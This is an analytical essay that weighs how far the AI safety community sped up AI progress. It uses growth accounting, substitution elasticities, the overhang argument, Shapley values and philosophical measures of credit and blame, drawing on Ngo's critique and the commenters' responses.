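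One commenter suggested that researchers could record ideas they were withholding by writing them down and publishing only a hash, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal it. Once someone else had published the idea, the researcher could release the text, and anyone could check that it matched the hash. Another commenter had considered this but decided against it, because proving that the recorded version of an idea was a good one would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. A third thought that having an idea is a small part of advancing AI, in which case a list of early ideas would be a poor guide to contribution even if everyone kept one.

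## When a share of inputs equals a share of output

Counts of money, people and ideas measure the inputs to AI progress, not the progress that resulted. A group that supplied a fifth of a lab's researchers may account for a fifth of its results or almost none, depending on how researchers, chips and ideas combine. Economists describe that relationship with a production function, a formula for the output that a given set of inputs can produce.

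### Production functions and growth accounting

A common production function is

output = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

K is capital, which in AI research mostly means computing power, and L is labour. A is productivity, which includes anything that gets more out of the same K and L. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) applies this approach to AI research and measures labour as the number of people in relevant occupations.

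The exponent *a* is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, meaning the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. If *a* is 0.5, then 10% more computing power gives about 5% more output. Growth accounting uses elasticities to divide growth among the inputs:

growth in output ≈ growth in A + *a* × growth in K + (1 − *a*) × growth in L

In an invented example where *a* is 0.5, computing power grows by 30%, staff by 10% and output by 25%. Computing power accounts for 15 points of the output growth and staff for 5. The remaining 5 points count as productivity growth, because the growth in computing power and staff doesn't explain them.

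Elasticities are hard to observe directly, so economists often use an input's share of total cost as an estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions under which this works. The lab must produce its output as cheaply as it can, which means shifting money between salaries and chips until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of output. Returns to scale must also be constant, so that doubling every input doubles the output. Under these conditions, an input that takes a third of the budget has an elasticity of one third.

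The safety community's contribution therefore depends on its share of an input and that input's share of costs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.7 as the elasticity for thinking work because labour makes up about 70% of research and development spending in US data, though it cautions that thinking work and human labour differ. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training AI models. If the community supplied 20% of the researchers and nobody replaced them, losing them would cut output by about 14% with an elasticity of 0.7, or 7% with an elasticity of a third.

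AI labs probably break both conditions at times. A lab that cannot find enough chips at any price spends less on them than they are worth to it. Microsoft's early discounts to OpenAI made computing power look like a smaller part of the project than it was. If some researchers accept lower pay because they believe in a lab's mission, the wage bill understates what they contribute. Cunningham and colleagues note that when a lab does not spend its money in the best way, cost shares still show what the lab believed each input was worth.

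This method works worst for ideas because many of them have no price. OpenAI paid Google nothing for the transformer, so a cost share would give the transformer no credit for GPT-3. Growth accounting would include the transformer's contribution in A, along with everything else the measured inputs don't explain.

Growth accounting also can't compare the founding of a lab with its later hiring, because going from no researchers to ten is an infinite percentage increase. The method is therefore a better guide to how the labs grew than to why they were founded, and the community had its strongest influence on their founding.

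### Losing a fifth of one input

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, 20 of them from the safety community, and loses those 20 while everything else stays the same. The effect on its output can be worked out under several production functions.

If output varies with the square root of the number of researchers, 100 researchers produce 10 units and 80 produce 8.94, about 11% less.

If each experiment needs one researcher and one machine, the inputs work in fixed proportions. In a field with 100 researchers and at least 100 machines, researchers limit output, so losing 20 of them cuts it by 20%. With only 80 machines, 20 researchers were already idle, so losing 20 doesn't reduce output. With 90 machines, output falls from 90 experiments to 80, or about 11%.

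Most real cases are somewhere between these two. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can stand in for another. If the price of researchers rises by 1% relative to computing power, a lab that is minimising its costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. With equal weights on computing power and researchers, the general formula is

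output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The table shows how much output the lab loses without the 20 researchers. In the middle column, the two inputs are equally plentiful. In the outer columns, the lab has four times as much of one as of the other.

| Elasticity of substitution | Researchers scarce | Balanced | Researchers plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (strong substitutes) | 6% | 10% | 14% |
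| 1 (the square-root case) | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.5 (complements) | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 20% | 20% | 0% |

For a balanced lab, the elasticity hardly matters unless the proportions are completely fixed. It matters much more in the outer columns, and more for a group that supplied most of an input, as the community did in Anthropic's first years. For example, if a balanced lab lost all its researchers, output would fall to zero at any σ of 1 or below, but only by about two thirds at a σ of 2.58.

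The community's share of an input equals its share of output only when inputs must be combined in fixed proportions and that input is the scarce one. OpenAI may have been close to this case in 2018, when it had a strong research team but was short of money. That is much less plausible for a lab that can raise $65 billion in one round.

### How far computing power can replace researchers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the most direct attempt to estimate σ for AI research. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Wages rose over the period while computing power became much cheaper, and Whitfill and Wu looked at how much the labs responded by using more computing power per employee.

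They got opposite answers depending on how they measured computing power. When they counted raw computing power, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes computing power a strong substitute for researchers. But as AI models get bigger, a useful experiment may need more computing power too, so they also counted how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its best model. That gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which computing power and researchers must be used in fixed proportions.

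Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. Their most important data are also weak. They had a figure showing that OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was a third of its training computing, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same year, in which about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the ratio stayed constant, its size does not affect the estimate of σ, but any large change over the decade could make both answers wrong. The staff figures also included salespeople and other non-researchers, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

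Other economists have mostly assumed a value. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used 1 in its main model and then tested how much that choice mattered. A common benchmark for capital and labour in the United States is 0.5 to 0.7, but *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) points out that it comes from traditional equipment, not AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complements, but uses "compute" to mean only the chips that run AI researchers. It leaves out the chips used for experiments, though it acknowledges that a shortage of them could hold back progress. In their paper with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu describe their own earlier findings as inconclusive.

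One objection to a σ near zero is that computing power for AI experiments has grown by perhaps eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while research labour has grown by three or four. If the two had to be used in fixed proportions, nearly all the extra computing power would have been wasted. Counting large experiments instead of raw computing power weakens the objection, because each large experiment now uses more computing power.

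Recent growth rates suggest that a fixed 20% share of researchers contributes less over time under both of Whitfill and Wu's answers, although neither answer shows how much it contributed at the start. The total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year, and staff at the frontier labs two to three times, so researchers have become scarcer relative to computing power. If the two are strong substitutes, losing a fifth of the researchers slows progress less than it used to. Meanwhile, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown four to five times a year, faster than the stock of chips, so a lab can run fewer full-size experiments per researcher. If researchers and experiments are complements, losing a fifth of the researchers again slows progress less than it used to.

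### From lost output to lost time

A loss of output can also be expressed as a delay. If an input grows steadily, a lab that loses a share *s* of it falls back to the level it had earlier:

delay = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))

Losing 20% costs 0.32 of a doubling, so the delay depends on how fast the input grows.

| Input | Time to double | Delay from losing 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Invented: doubles every year | 12 months | 3.9 months |
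| Frontier labs' staff, growing 2 to 3 times a year | 8 to 12 months | 2.4 to 3.9 months |
| Stock of AI chips, growing 3.3 times a year | 7 months | 2.3 months |
| Training compute, growing 4 to 5 times a year | 5 to 6 months | 1.7 to 1.9 months |
| Invented: doubles every three months | 3 months | 1 month |

These delays come from using the growth rates to convert the 20%, an invented figure, into months. They are not estimates of how far the safety community moved any date.

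Losing part of one input delays output by less than it delays that input. In the square-root case, if researchers and computing power both double every year, losing a fifth of the researchers sets their number back four months but sets output back only about two, because computing power keeps growing on schedule.

The formula also assumes steady growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats the total computing power used for AI research and development as growing at a constant rate, but the best data cover only training. If growth slowed, the same 20% would mean a longer delay, nearly eight months for a lab whose computing power doubled only every two years.

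We can run the formula backwards to roughly check claims about the community's effect. The commenter on Richard Ngo's history guessed that the community had brought AI forward by at most 24 to 48 months, which is a very high ceiling. Even a 24-month speedup would require the community to have supplied 75% of an input that doubles every year, or 95% of one that grows 4.5 times a year. No share in the financial or staffing records comes close to that for the whole industry. A speedup that large is plausible only if early contributions changed how fast the inputs grew, for example by starting the race between the labs.

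### Average, marginal and early contributions

In the square-root case, the share of output contributed by 20 researchers out of 100 can be calculated in three ways. If credit is split equally, the 20 get 20%, which is their average contribution. If they are the last to arrive, they add 11%, because the other 80 were already producing 8.94 of the 10 units. If they are the first, they produce √20, or 4.47 units, which is 45% of the final output.

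The marginal contribution is the output added by one more unit of an input. With 100 researchers, the average researcher accounts for 0.1 units of output, but the hundredth adds only 0.05. The marginal figure matters for deciding whether to take a job at a lab, while the average may be better for judging who built the lab. Part of the disagreement over whether safety-minded recruits still speed up AI is about this difference. The community could have supplied a large average share of the early work even if one more recruit now adds very little.

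Arriving first doesn't by itself justify the 45%, because that figure only shows that a small team gets more from each member. The size of early work's effects years later depends on what it led to, and there are reasons to expect those effects to grow and reasons to expect them to fade.

The effects of an early contribution can grow if progress pays for more progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI brings in revenue and investment, which buy more chips and data, which produce better AI. They note that the labs' budgets depend mostly on investors' expectations, not current revenue. An early result that persuades investors can therefore be worth far more than it cost. How much of the later money to credit to that result depends on whether something else would have persuaded them.

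In another loop, AI systems help to improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if a one-point rise in a standard index of AI ability made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual effect since the launch of coding agents is 9%, three fifths of that threshold. On those numbers, any boost to research would produce a further boost three fifths as large, then three fifths of that, and so on, for a total of about two and a half times the original. But this loop cannot have magnified the community's early contributions much, because the models of the 2010s could not do research.

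An early contribution's share of the total shrinks if it adds a fixed amount while the total keeps growing. In a hypothetical example, a discovery in the first year accounts for 20% of everything known about training models efficiently, and total knowledge then triples every year, in line with one estimate of recent progress. If the discovery adds a fixed amount, it makes up about 7% of the total after one year, 2% after two and less than 0.1% after five. If every later discovery builds on it, its share stays at 20%.

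The evidence favours something between those two cases. New discoveries in computer chips, farming, software and AI have mostly become harder to make over time. So an early lead in ideas probably shrinks, but more slowly than the example with fixed amounts implies. An early lead in computing power disappears faster, because a chip used in 2018 helps a model trained in 2026 only through what researchers learned from it.

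### The overhang argument

The overhang argument is the main case that early progress does less harm than it seems to. According to this argument, using up unused potential now makes progress slower near the dangerous stage. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson discussed overhangs in 2008, with hardware running ahead of algorithms, but people only later treated them as a reason to speed up. Paul Christiano compared the unused potential of language models to "dry tinder", because investment would rush in once people saw what the models could do.

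A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that an AI system's ability depends only on how many chips the lab uses, and that systems become dangerous somewhere between 16 and 64 units of chips. The chip supply starts at 1 unit and doubles every year. Labs either start building AI immediately or wait four years and then take a year to catch up with the supply. In the last two rows, the supply starts doubling every six months a year after the labs begin work.

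| Chip supply | Labs start | Reaches 16 units | Reaches 64 units | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Immediately | Year 4 | Year 6 | 24 months |
| Fixed | Year 4 | Year 4.8 | Year 6 | 14 months |
| Responds to AI | Immediately | Year 2.5 | Year 3.5 | 12 months |
| Responds to AI | Year 4 | Year 4.8 | Year 5.5 | 8 months |

The argument works very well if the supply of chips is fixed, because starting early gives people ten more months to study nearly dangerous systems without making the most capable systems arrive sooner. If the supply grows in response, starting early still adds four months between nearly dangerous systems and the most capable ones, but both arrive about two years sooner. How good that trade is depends on whether people would have used the two years well.

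In *What just happened?*, Ngo objects that people in AI safety have found a reason to speed up every input. He calls their reasoning a "bottleneck of the gaps", because they always take the limiting factor to be whatever nobody in the field has yet decided to work on. Besides algorithms and investment, his examples include safety-minded people in Washington who worked on visas for AI researchers, and others who considered starting a Europe-wide AI project.

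Ngo adds that in the most basic model of progress, doing things earlier lets people do more later. Christiano himself had argued that AI would gradually speed up its own development, which implies that early advances compound. Ngo also thinks it is getting harder to argue that chips are the fixed input, since AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. A commenter replied that chip factories are already at capacity, so more money cannot quickly produce more chips. That may be true in any single year, but the 3.3-fold annual growth in the stock of chips is much closer to the model's responsive case than to its fixed one.

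Ngo's last point concerns a "software-only singularity", a runaway improvement in AI that comes from better algorithms without more chips. Several AI safety researchers, including Christiano, take this possibility seriously. Ngo doesn't expect it, but he argues that anyone who does has given up the assumption that hardware would limit AI progress. It follows, he argues, that work they once justified as reducing the overhang has brought the runaway closer.

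One commenter disagreed, since having fewer chips would also slow a software-driven takeoff. Another accepted this but thought efforts to use up the overhang had come at close to the worst possible time, because the takeoff now looks likely to coincide with the steepest growth in hardware spending. Sam Marks, who defended much of the work Ngo criticised, agreed that the overhang arguments seem "bad or half-baked in retrospect". A reader who had once found them extremely convincing has partly changed their mind, and now doubts that delaying language models by four years would have made later progress much faster.

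The answer depends partly on σ, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine. If computing power and researchers are complements, AI systems that do research will soon run short of chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that a software-only explosion would then require each discovery to make the next one easier, which they find fairly implausible. Hardware would remain the limiting input, as the overhang argument requires. If the two are substitutes, better algorithms could keep improving AI without many more chips, and the case for early work on algorithms would be much weaker.

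## Counterfactuals, Shapley values and shared responsibility

The calculations about a lab losing a fifth of its researchers assumed that nobody would replace them. In practice somebody often would, and how much this matters depends on the rule for dividing credit. A case with two possible funders shows the differences.

A new lab needs one funder, and Ana pays. If she had refused, Ben would have paid the same amount on the same day. The lab later produces something worth 1 unit.

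Ana supplied all the money, so her input share is 100%. Her counterfactual contribution is zero, because Ben's money would have led to the same result. Ben's counterfactual contribution is also zero. The founders' is 1, because without them there would have been nothing to fund.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, averages each party's credit over every order in which the founders and the two funders could have joined. In each order, the lab exists once the founders and at least one funder have joined, and whoever completes that combination gets the whole unit of credit.

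| Order of arrival | Who completes the lab |
|---|---|
| Founders, Ana, Ben | Ana |
| Founders, Ben, Ana | Ben |
| Ana, founders, Ben | Founders |
| Ana, Ben, founders | Founders |
| Ben, founders, Ana | Founders |
| Ben, Ana, founders | Founders |

The founders complete the lab in four of the six orders, so their Shapley value is two thirds. Ana and Ben get one sixth each.

Ben gets as much credit as Ana although he never paid anything, because the calculation uses what each combination of people could have done, regardless of what they actually did. That is an odd way to work out who built the lab, but it makes more sense as a measure of bargaining power, since Ben's willingness to pay would have let the founders press Ana for better terms.

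Real replacements are rarely as good as Ben. Suppose his money would have produced a lab worth only a fraction *b* of the one Ana funded. Then

Ana's counterfactual contribution = 1 − *b*

Ana's Shapley value = (3 − 2*b*) ÷ 6

If *b* is a half, Ana's counterfactual contribution is a half and her Shapley value is a third. If nobody could have replaced her, her counterfactual contribution is 1 and her Shapley value is a half. Her Shapley value falls quickly as the number of perfect replacements grows. When *n* funders would each have paid, each has a Shapley value of 1 ÷ (*n* × (*n* + 1)), which is less than 1% for ten funders.

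### Parfit's rescue missions

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argued that splitting credit equally among everyone who took part leads people to bad choices, even though it seems fair. He called equal splitting the "share-of-the-total" view and tested it on rescue missions in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*.

In one mission, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and it takes four people on a platform to raise the lift that will save them. Three are ready, and Carla could be the fourth. If she goes elsewhere instead, she can save ten other people on her own, and a fifth rescuer will take her place. If she joins, her share of the hundred lives is 25. Since 25 is more than ten, the share-of-the-total view implies that she should join, even though the ten would then die and the miners would have been saved without her. In a Philosophy Now retelling,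 the hundred lives are divided among five rescuers, so her share is 20, but the conclusion is the same.

In another mission, nobody can take Carla's place, and the hundred will die unless she joins. She could instead save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the hundred is still 25, so the same view implies that she should save the fifty and let the hundred die.

Ana is like Carla when there is a spare rescuer. If Ana had given her money to a malaria charity, both the charity and the lab would have had funding. A founder whose lab would collapse without her is like Carla when nobody can take her place. If that lab does harm, the founder can't reduce her responsibility to a quarter by pointing to three co-founders.

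Judging people only by the difference they make can leave no one responsible for a harm. If two people shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed, neither made a difference. In 1984 Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if the act does no harm by itself. The same reasoning might apply to Anthropic's early investors, if the first round would have closed without any one of them.

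Philosophers have since argued about whether this fits with the rest of Parfit's view. Eggleston, in *Does Participation Matter?*, saw an inconsistency, because Parfit's reasons for rejecting the share-of-the-total view seem to imply that merely taking part doesn't matter. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) defends a reading of Parfit's claim that is meant to be neither trivial nor in conflict with his original wording. Parfit had already changed his mind in *What We Together Do* (1988), a draft he described as very rough. He wrote there that "the mistake was mine" and that nobody ever needs to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

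People who want to share out credit can answer that the shares should not have been equal, and that Shapley values can take into account what Carla could do elsewhere. She can save fifty people alone, all four together can save a hundred, and if nobody can replace her, the other three can save nobody without her. Averaging what each person adds over every order in which the four could join credits Carla with 62.5 lives and each of the others with 12.5. She gets more credit for joining than the fifty she would get for leaving, so seeking the most credit no longer leads her to the worse choice. But the calculation requires knowing that the best plan for the whole group saves a hundred people, and anyone who knows that already knows what Carla should do.

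### The argument for Shapley values

Effective altruists have mostly used counterfactuals. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, wrote in *Doing Good Better* that "what matters is not who does good but whether good is done". *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* opens with this line.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, made a detailed case for replacing counterfactuals with Shapley values, while admitting to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship". His main complaint was that people's counterfactual contributions don't add up to the total. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and each would have done so without the other, so each has a counterfactual contribution of zero. When several people are all essential, each can claim the entire result.

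In one of Sempere's examples, ten people each copy GPT-2 and release it at a time when this is harmful. The first release does all the damage, 10 million units. Each person's counterfactual harm is zero, because the other nine would have released it anyway. The Shapley value assigns each of them 1 million units of harm.

The formal argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule with four attractive properties: the shares add up to the total, people who contribute equally get equal shares, someone who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares from two separate projects can be added together. Sempere describes the last property as indifference to who came first, and expected it to be the most controversial. It matters a lot for AI, because much of the argument for crediting safety-motivated funders depends on how early they paid.

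*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* describes the Shapley value as the "indisputably correct" way to think about cooperation, which goes too far. The proof shows that only the Shapley value has all of these properties, but it can't show that credit ought to have them. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* defends credits that add up to more than the total. If a debater wins by two votes to one, the debater and the two judges who voted for them were each essential to the win, and saying so isn't contradictory.

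In one of Sempere's examples, one charity's spending attracts another's, and the division of credit depends on what the second charity would otherwise have done with its money. The same method can be applied to OpenAI, whose donors gave $133 million before Microsoft invested $1 billion. If each dollar spent at OpenAI did one dollar's worth of work on AI progress, and Microsoft would have spent its billion on something else without OpenAI, the donors' credit for the $1.13 billion depends on how much that alternative would have done for AI.

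| Value to AI of Microsoft's alternative, per dollar | Donors' counterfactual contribution | Donors' Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 56% |
| Half as much as at OpenAI | 56% | 34% |
| The same as at OpenAI | 12% | 12% |

The donors supplied 12% of the money. They deserve more than 12% of the credit only if the work they funded at OpenAI made Microsoft's money more useful than it would have been elsewhere. Microsoft could have spent the billion on its own AI research, so the top row gives the donors too much credit. But 12% is probably too low, because Microsoft chose to pay for OpenAI's team even though it had its own researchers. These figures cover all the donors, and the safety community gave between a quarter and a half of the donations.

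### Who is on the list of players

A Shapley value depends on who counts as a player, and that choice can largely determine the result. In Sempere's example of a vaccination campaign in India, a small charity sends reminders that get an extra 500,000 people vaccinated. If the government counts as one player, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 people. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them essential, the charity's value falls to about 45,000.

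Ana's Shapley value also drops, from one sixth to 1 in 132, if the lab has ten founders and all ten are essential. It is unclear which potential funders to count, since nearly anyone with enough money might have funded the lab, and counting more of them reduces Ana's share.

Sempere's hiring example depends on the same choice. An organisation fills a job worth 100 units from several equally good applicants, each of whom would otherwise do nothing useful. For seven applicants, he gave the organisation 85.71 and each applicant 2.38, but those figures are for six. With seven, the organisation gets 87.5 and each applicant about 1.8. Either way, most of the credit goes to whoever created the job. If this applies to the labs, the founders get most of the credit for the community's contribution, and counting safety-minded employees misses most of it.

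For measuring the safety community, the most important choice is whether to treat it as one player.

| Who belongs to the community | Its counterfactual contribution | Its Shapley value as one player |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1/6 |
| Ana and Ben | 1 | 1/2 |
| The founders | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ana and the founders | 1 | 1 |

If Ana and Ben both belong to the community, neither made a difference alone, but together they were essential. Ana is right that somebody else would have paid, but that doesn't excuse the community.

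In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo expects that ChatGPT's developers reasoned that someone else would release a chatbot if they didn't. He argues that the people most likely to do so were alignment researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic, who justified their own work in the same way. Ngo calls the result a "colossal coordination failure".

How much the community as a whole sped up chatbots depends on how soon outsiders would have produced one. Google had LaMDA, so outsiders probably would have done so eventually. But the delay would have been longer than the gap between OpenAI and its nearest safety-minded rival, which is the gap an individual at OpenAI would have had in mind.

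### Whether credit should guide choices

Sempere argued that people who maximise their own Shapley value produce the best total result. This holds only if they are still deciding together. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. A large project costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, while two small projects cost $1,000 and do 10 units each. Funding both small projects does more good, 20 units in total. It also gives each donor a higher Shapley value, 10 instead of 7.5.

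But suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the large project and can't get it back. Alice's Shapley value would be 7.5 if she completed that project and 10 if she funded a small one, so by that measure she should fund the small one. The world would then get 10 units of value instead of 15. Alice is in the same position as Carla when nobody can replace her, and she ought to complete Bob's project. When other people's decisions are fixed, the right choice is the one with the greatest counterfactual value, even if its Shapley value is lower.

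Shapley values are more useful when the other decisions are still open, which is often true for large donors. In *Shapley Values II*, Sempere (2020) proposed them as an answer to the question of how donors should coordinate, which Open Philanthropy had listed as one that might affect its grantmaking. He thought the charity evaluator GiveWell might once have used a method that was too harsh on the other donor.

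People's decisions can also be linked without any agreement between them. In the GPT-2 example, suppose there is a 10% chance that one person's refusal would lead the other nine to refuse as well. The expected effect of refusing is then 10% of 10 million, or 1 million units, which equals the Shapley value. If the chance is 1%, the Shapley value overstates the expected effect by a factor of ten.

Ngo recommends acting as if one were choosing for a much wider group of people. His reasons include that others copy what they see, that a person's conduct sets norms for the field, and that underestimating one's influence is more dangerous than overestimating it. He thinks anyone who followed this principle would be much less likely to join an unethical organisation to limit the harm it does.

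His commenters showed that the principle can also support the opposite conclusion. If everyone worried about AI had refused to build it, people at Google, Facebook and Nvidia who weren't worried would have built it. One commenter argued that this would have taken longer, but that the critics would then have been outsiders with no warnings from lab leaders to quote. Deciding for a wider group whether it should have joined the labs still requires an estimate of what would have happened if it hadn't.

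Such estimates are especially hard for labs, because funding a lab is closer to all-or-nothing than buying mosquito nets. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, object that charity evaluation assumes benefits rise smoothly with a programme's size, which is often false. A grant may matter enormously if it takes a lab past the minimum it needs to survive, but change almost nothing if it comes a year later.

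Dividing credit makes more sense after the event, for deciding whom to trust or reward, but even then it can overlook restraint. Jan Kulveit, whose group held back ideas that might have sped up AI, told Ngo that people get almost no credit for steps they didn't take. Another commenter replied that anyone can claim not to have done something, and suggested charging people for the harm they cause instead, much as a government taxes pollution.

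### Degrees of causation and responsibility

Computer scientists and philosophers have tried to define how much of a cause someone was without asking what they should have done. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the idea that someone who wins an election 11–0 owes less to each voter than someone who wins 6–5. They define

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the result depended on this one. In a 6–5 vote, *k* is zero and each winning voter has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch first, so each voter has a responsibility of one sixth. According to Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, experiments have found that this roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

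Ana's responsibility depends on how we describe the case. If the facts are that Ana paid and Ben was willing to, one fact, Ben's willingness, would have to change for the lab to depend on Ana, so her responsibility is 1/2. Ben's is also 1/2, by the same reasoning. A finer description adds that Ben did not pay. If we hold that fact fixed, the lab depends completely on Ana without any other change, so her responsibility is 1 and Ben's is 0.

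*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) has an example with the same structure as the Ana and Ben case. Chockler and Halpern's measure, translated to combinations of players, is 1 divided by the size of the smallest group that is enough to bring about the result. Ana, Ben and the founders all get a half, because each belongs to a successful pair. The measure ignores that the founders belong to both pairs, which is why the paper prefers a value based on Shapley's.

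The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees build instead on a test from legal theory, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with Halpern's own approach. Braham and van Hees measure a person's degree of causation, roughly, as the number of times their act plays that role divided by the number of times anyone's act does. Ben did nothing, so the only sufficient set contains Ana's payment and the founders' work, and each gets half.

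| Measure | Ana | Ben | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the money | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Counterfactual contribution | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shapley value | 17% | 17% | 67% |
| Chockler and Halpern, if Ben's willingness counts | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Chockler and Halpern, if only payments count | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Smallest successful group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Braham and van Hees | 50% | 0% | 50% |

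Ana's share of the credit ranges from 0% to 100% depending on the measure, even though the facts of the case are the same. Braham and van Hees's measure seems the most sensible for a history of who built the lab, because it gives Ben nothing and splits the credit between Ana and the founders. It doesn't predict what would have changed if Ana had refused, which is what a donor needs to know.

### Blame

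Someone can cause harm without deserving blame, or deserve blame without causing harm. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility they should have expected to have, given what they knew. For example, ten marksmen in a firing squad shoot, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have none, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of one tenth.

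Suppose Ana had thought there was an 80% chance that somebody like Ben would pay if she didn't. If the description counts Ben's willingness to pay, her degree of blame is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, while her expected counterfactual contribution is 0.2. Both numbers depend on what she believed when she paid, so learning later that Ben existed doesn't change them.

The formal measure leaves out intentions. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million mainly to gain influence over its safety work. Someone who gave the same sum to get rich would have contributed just as much to AI progress, but most people would judge the two donors differently. Ngo allows that people may have had reasonable arguments for accelerating language models at the time, but he thinks it much more likely that they were rationalising what they already wanted to do.

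Blame also depends on what else a person could have done. Ngo uses the word "pessimization" for producing the opposite of one's stated goals. One commenter objected that the word should mean doing worse than if the community had done nothing, and thought that by this standard the community had helped alignment more than hurt it. A second commenter agreed that the community probably hadn't made alignment worse than if it had never existed, but thought it might well have done worse than if it had taken obvious alternatives, such as staying out of the labs and refusing capabilities work.

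Comparing what the community did with the best it could have done is a fairer way to assign blame, provided people could have seen the better option at the time. It is a poor way to measure how much the community contributed to AI, since a group can fall short of its best option while contributing little.

Ngo's central charge is about trust more than the size of the harm. He argues that nobody should give great power to people who keep producing the opposite of what they intended, or to communities that don't hold them to account. Ana could not answer this charge by showing that her counterfactual contribution was zero.

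### Counting costs and benefits equally broadly

The 2026 dispute over whether to count the labs as a harm of the safety community's recruitment efforts is largely about which of those efforts' effects to include. In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, one person counted the founding of the three labs as a harm of capacity building. Another commenter, who appears to be Oliver Habryka, replied that the benefits must then be counted just as broadly. He named the community's long public record of concern about AI and its role as one of the few places people turn to when they want to work out what to do about it. He thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from accelerating AI, though he also found it plausible that the net effect was strongly negative.

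Another participant agreed and added that a world without the movement would probably face the same risks "more blindly". On this view, the world wouldn't have gained much useful time without the labs, because they hadn't sped AI up enough. Neither participant estimated the size of the acceleration or the benefits.

Habryka's rule is right for judging the community as a whole. A world without the community would lack its research and warnings as well as its part in founding the labs. Counting only its part in founding the labs means comparing the real world with one in which the community still did its research and gave its warnings.

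The rule still allows criticism of the founding or funding of a particular lab. The right comparison for Open Philanthropy's OpenAI grant is a world in which the community still did its research and gave its warnings but the foundation kept the $30 million. Most of the movement's benefits appear in both worlds and cancel out, leaving those of the grant itself, such as the board seat. A defender who counts the whole movement's benefits here is also drawing the boundary inconsistently.

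Some benefits do depend on the labs, which makes the two harder to separate. When the head of an AI company warns about AI, people listen partly because he runs one. Anyone who credits the community with those warnings also has to hold it responsible for the company.

The replacement argument also has to apply to both harms and benefits. If somebody else would have founded the labs, somebody else might have worried about them. I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge wrote about runaway machine intelligence long before there was a community. In the discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter understood another to doubt that the community had made interpretability research start earlier or grow faster. If that doubt is justified, the community contributed to interpretability research, but its benefits might have come just as soon without the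 community.

A commenter on Ngo's history made the complaint about inconsistency more harshly. They wrote that the only way to conclude that speeding everything up makes AI safer is "a kind of accounting fraud" that counts the good effects of one's actions as counterfactual but not the bad ones. They were answering someone who had argued that more capable AI may be the most likely route to safety, because the technology won't "uninvent itself". That person called the charge ungenerous and said that counterfactual accounting cuts both ways. They argued that even a lab that refused to race commercially would have to keep up with the frontier to have any effect on safety.

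The charge is easier to test with a formula. If a person's work does *b* units of good and *c* units of harm, and others would have supplied a fraction *r*b of the good and *r*c of the harm, then

net effect = *b* × (1 − *r*b) − *c* × (1 − *r*c)

In an invented example, a researcher's safety work does 10 units of good and their part in speeding up AI does 12 units of harm.

| Good that others would have done | Harm that others would have done | Net effect |
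|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −2 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.2 |
| 20% | 90% | +6.8 |
| 0% | 100% | +10 |

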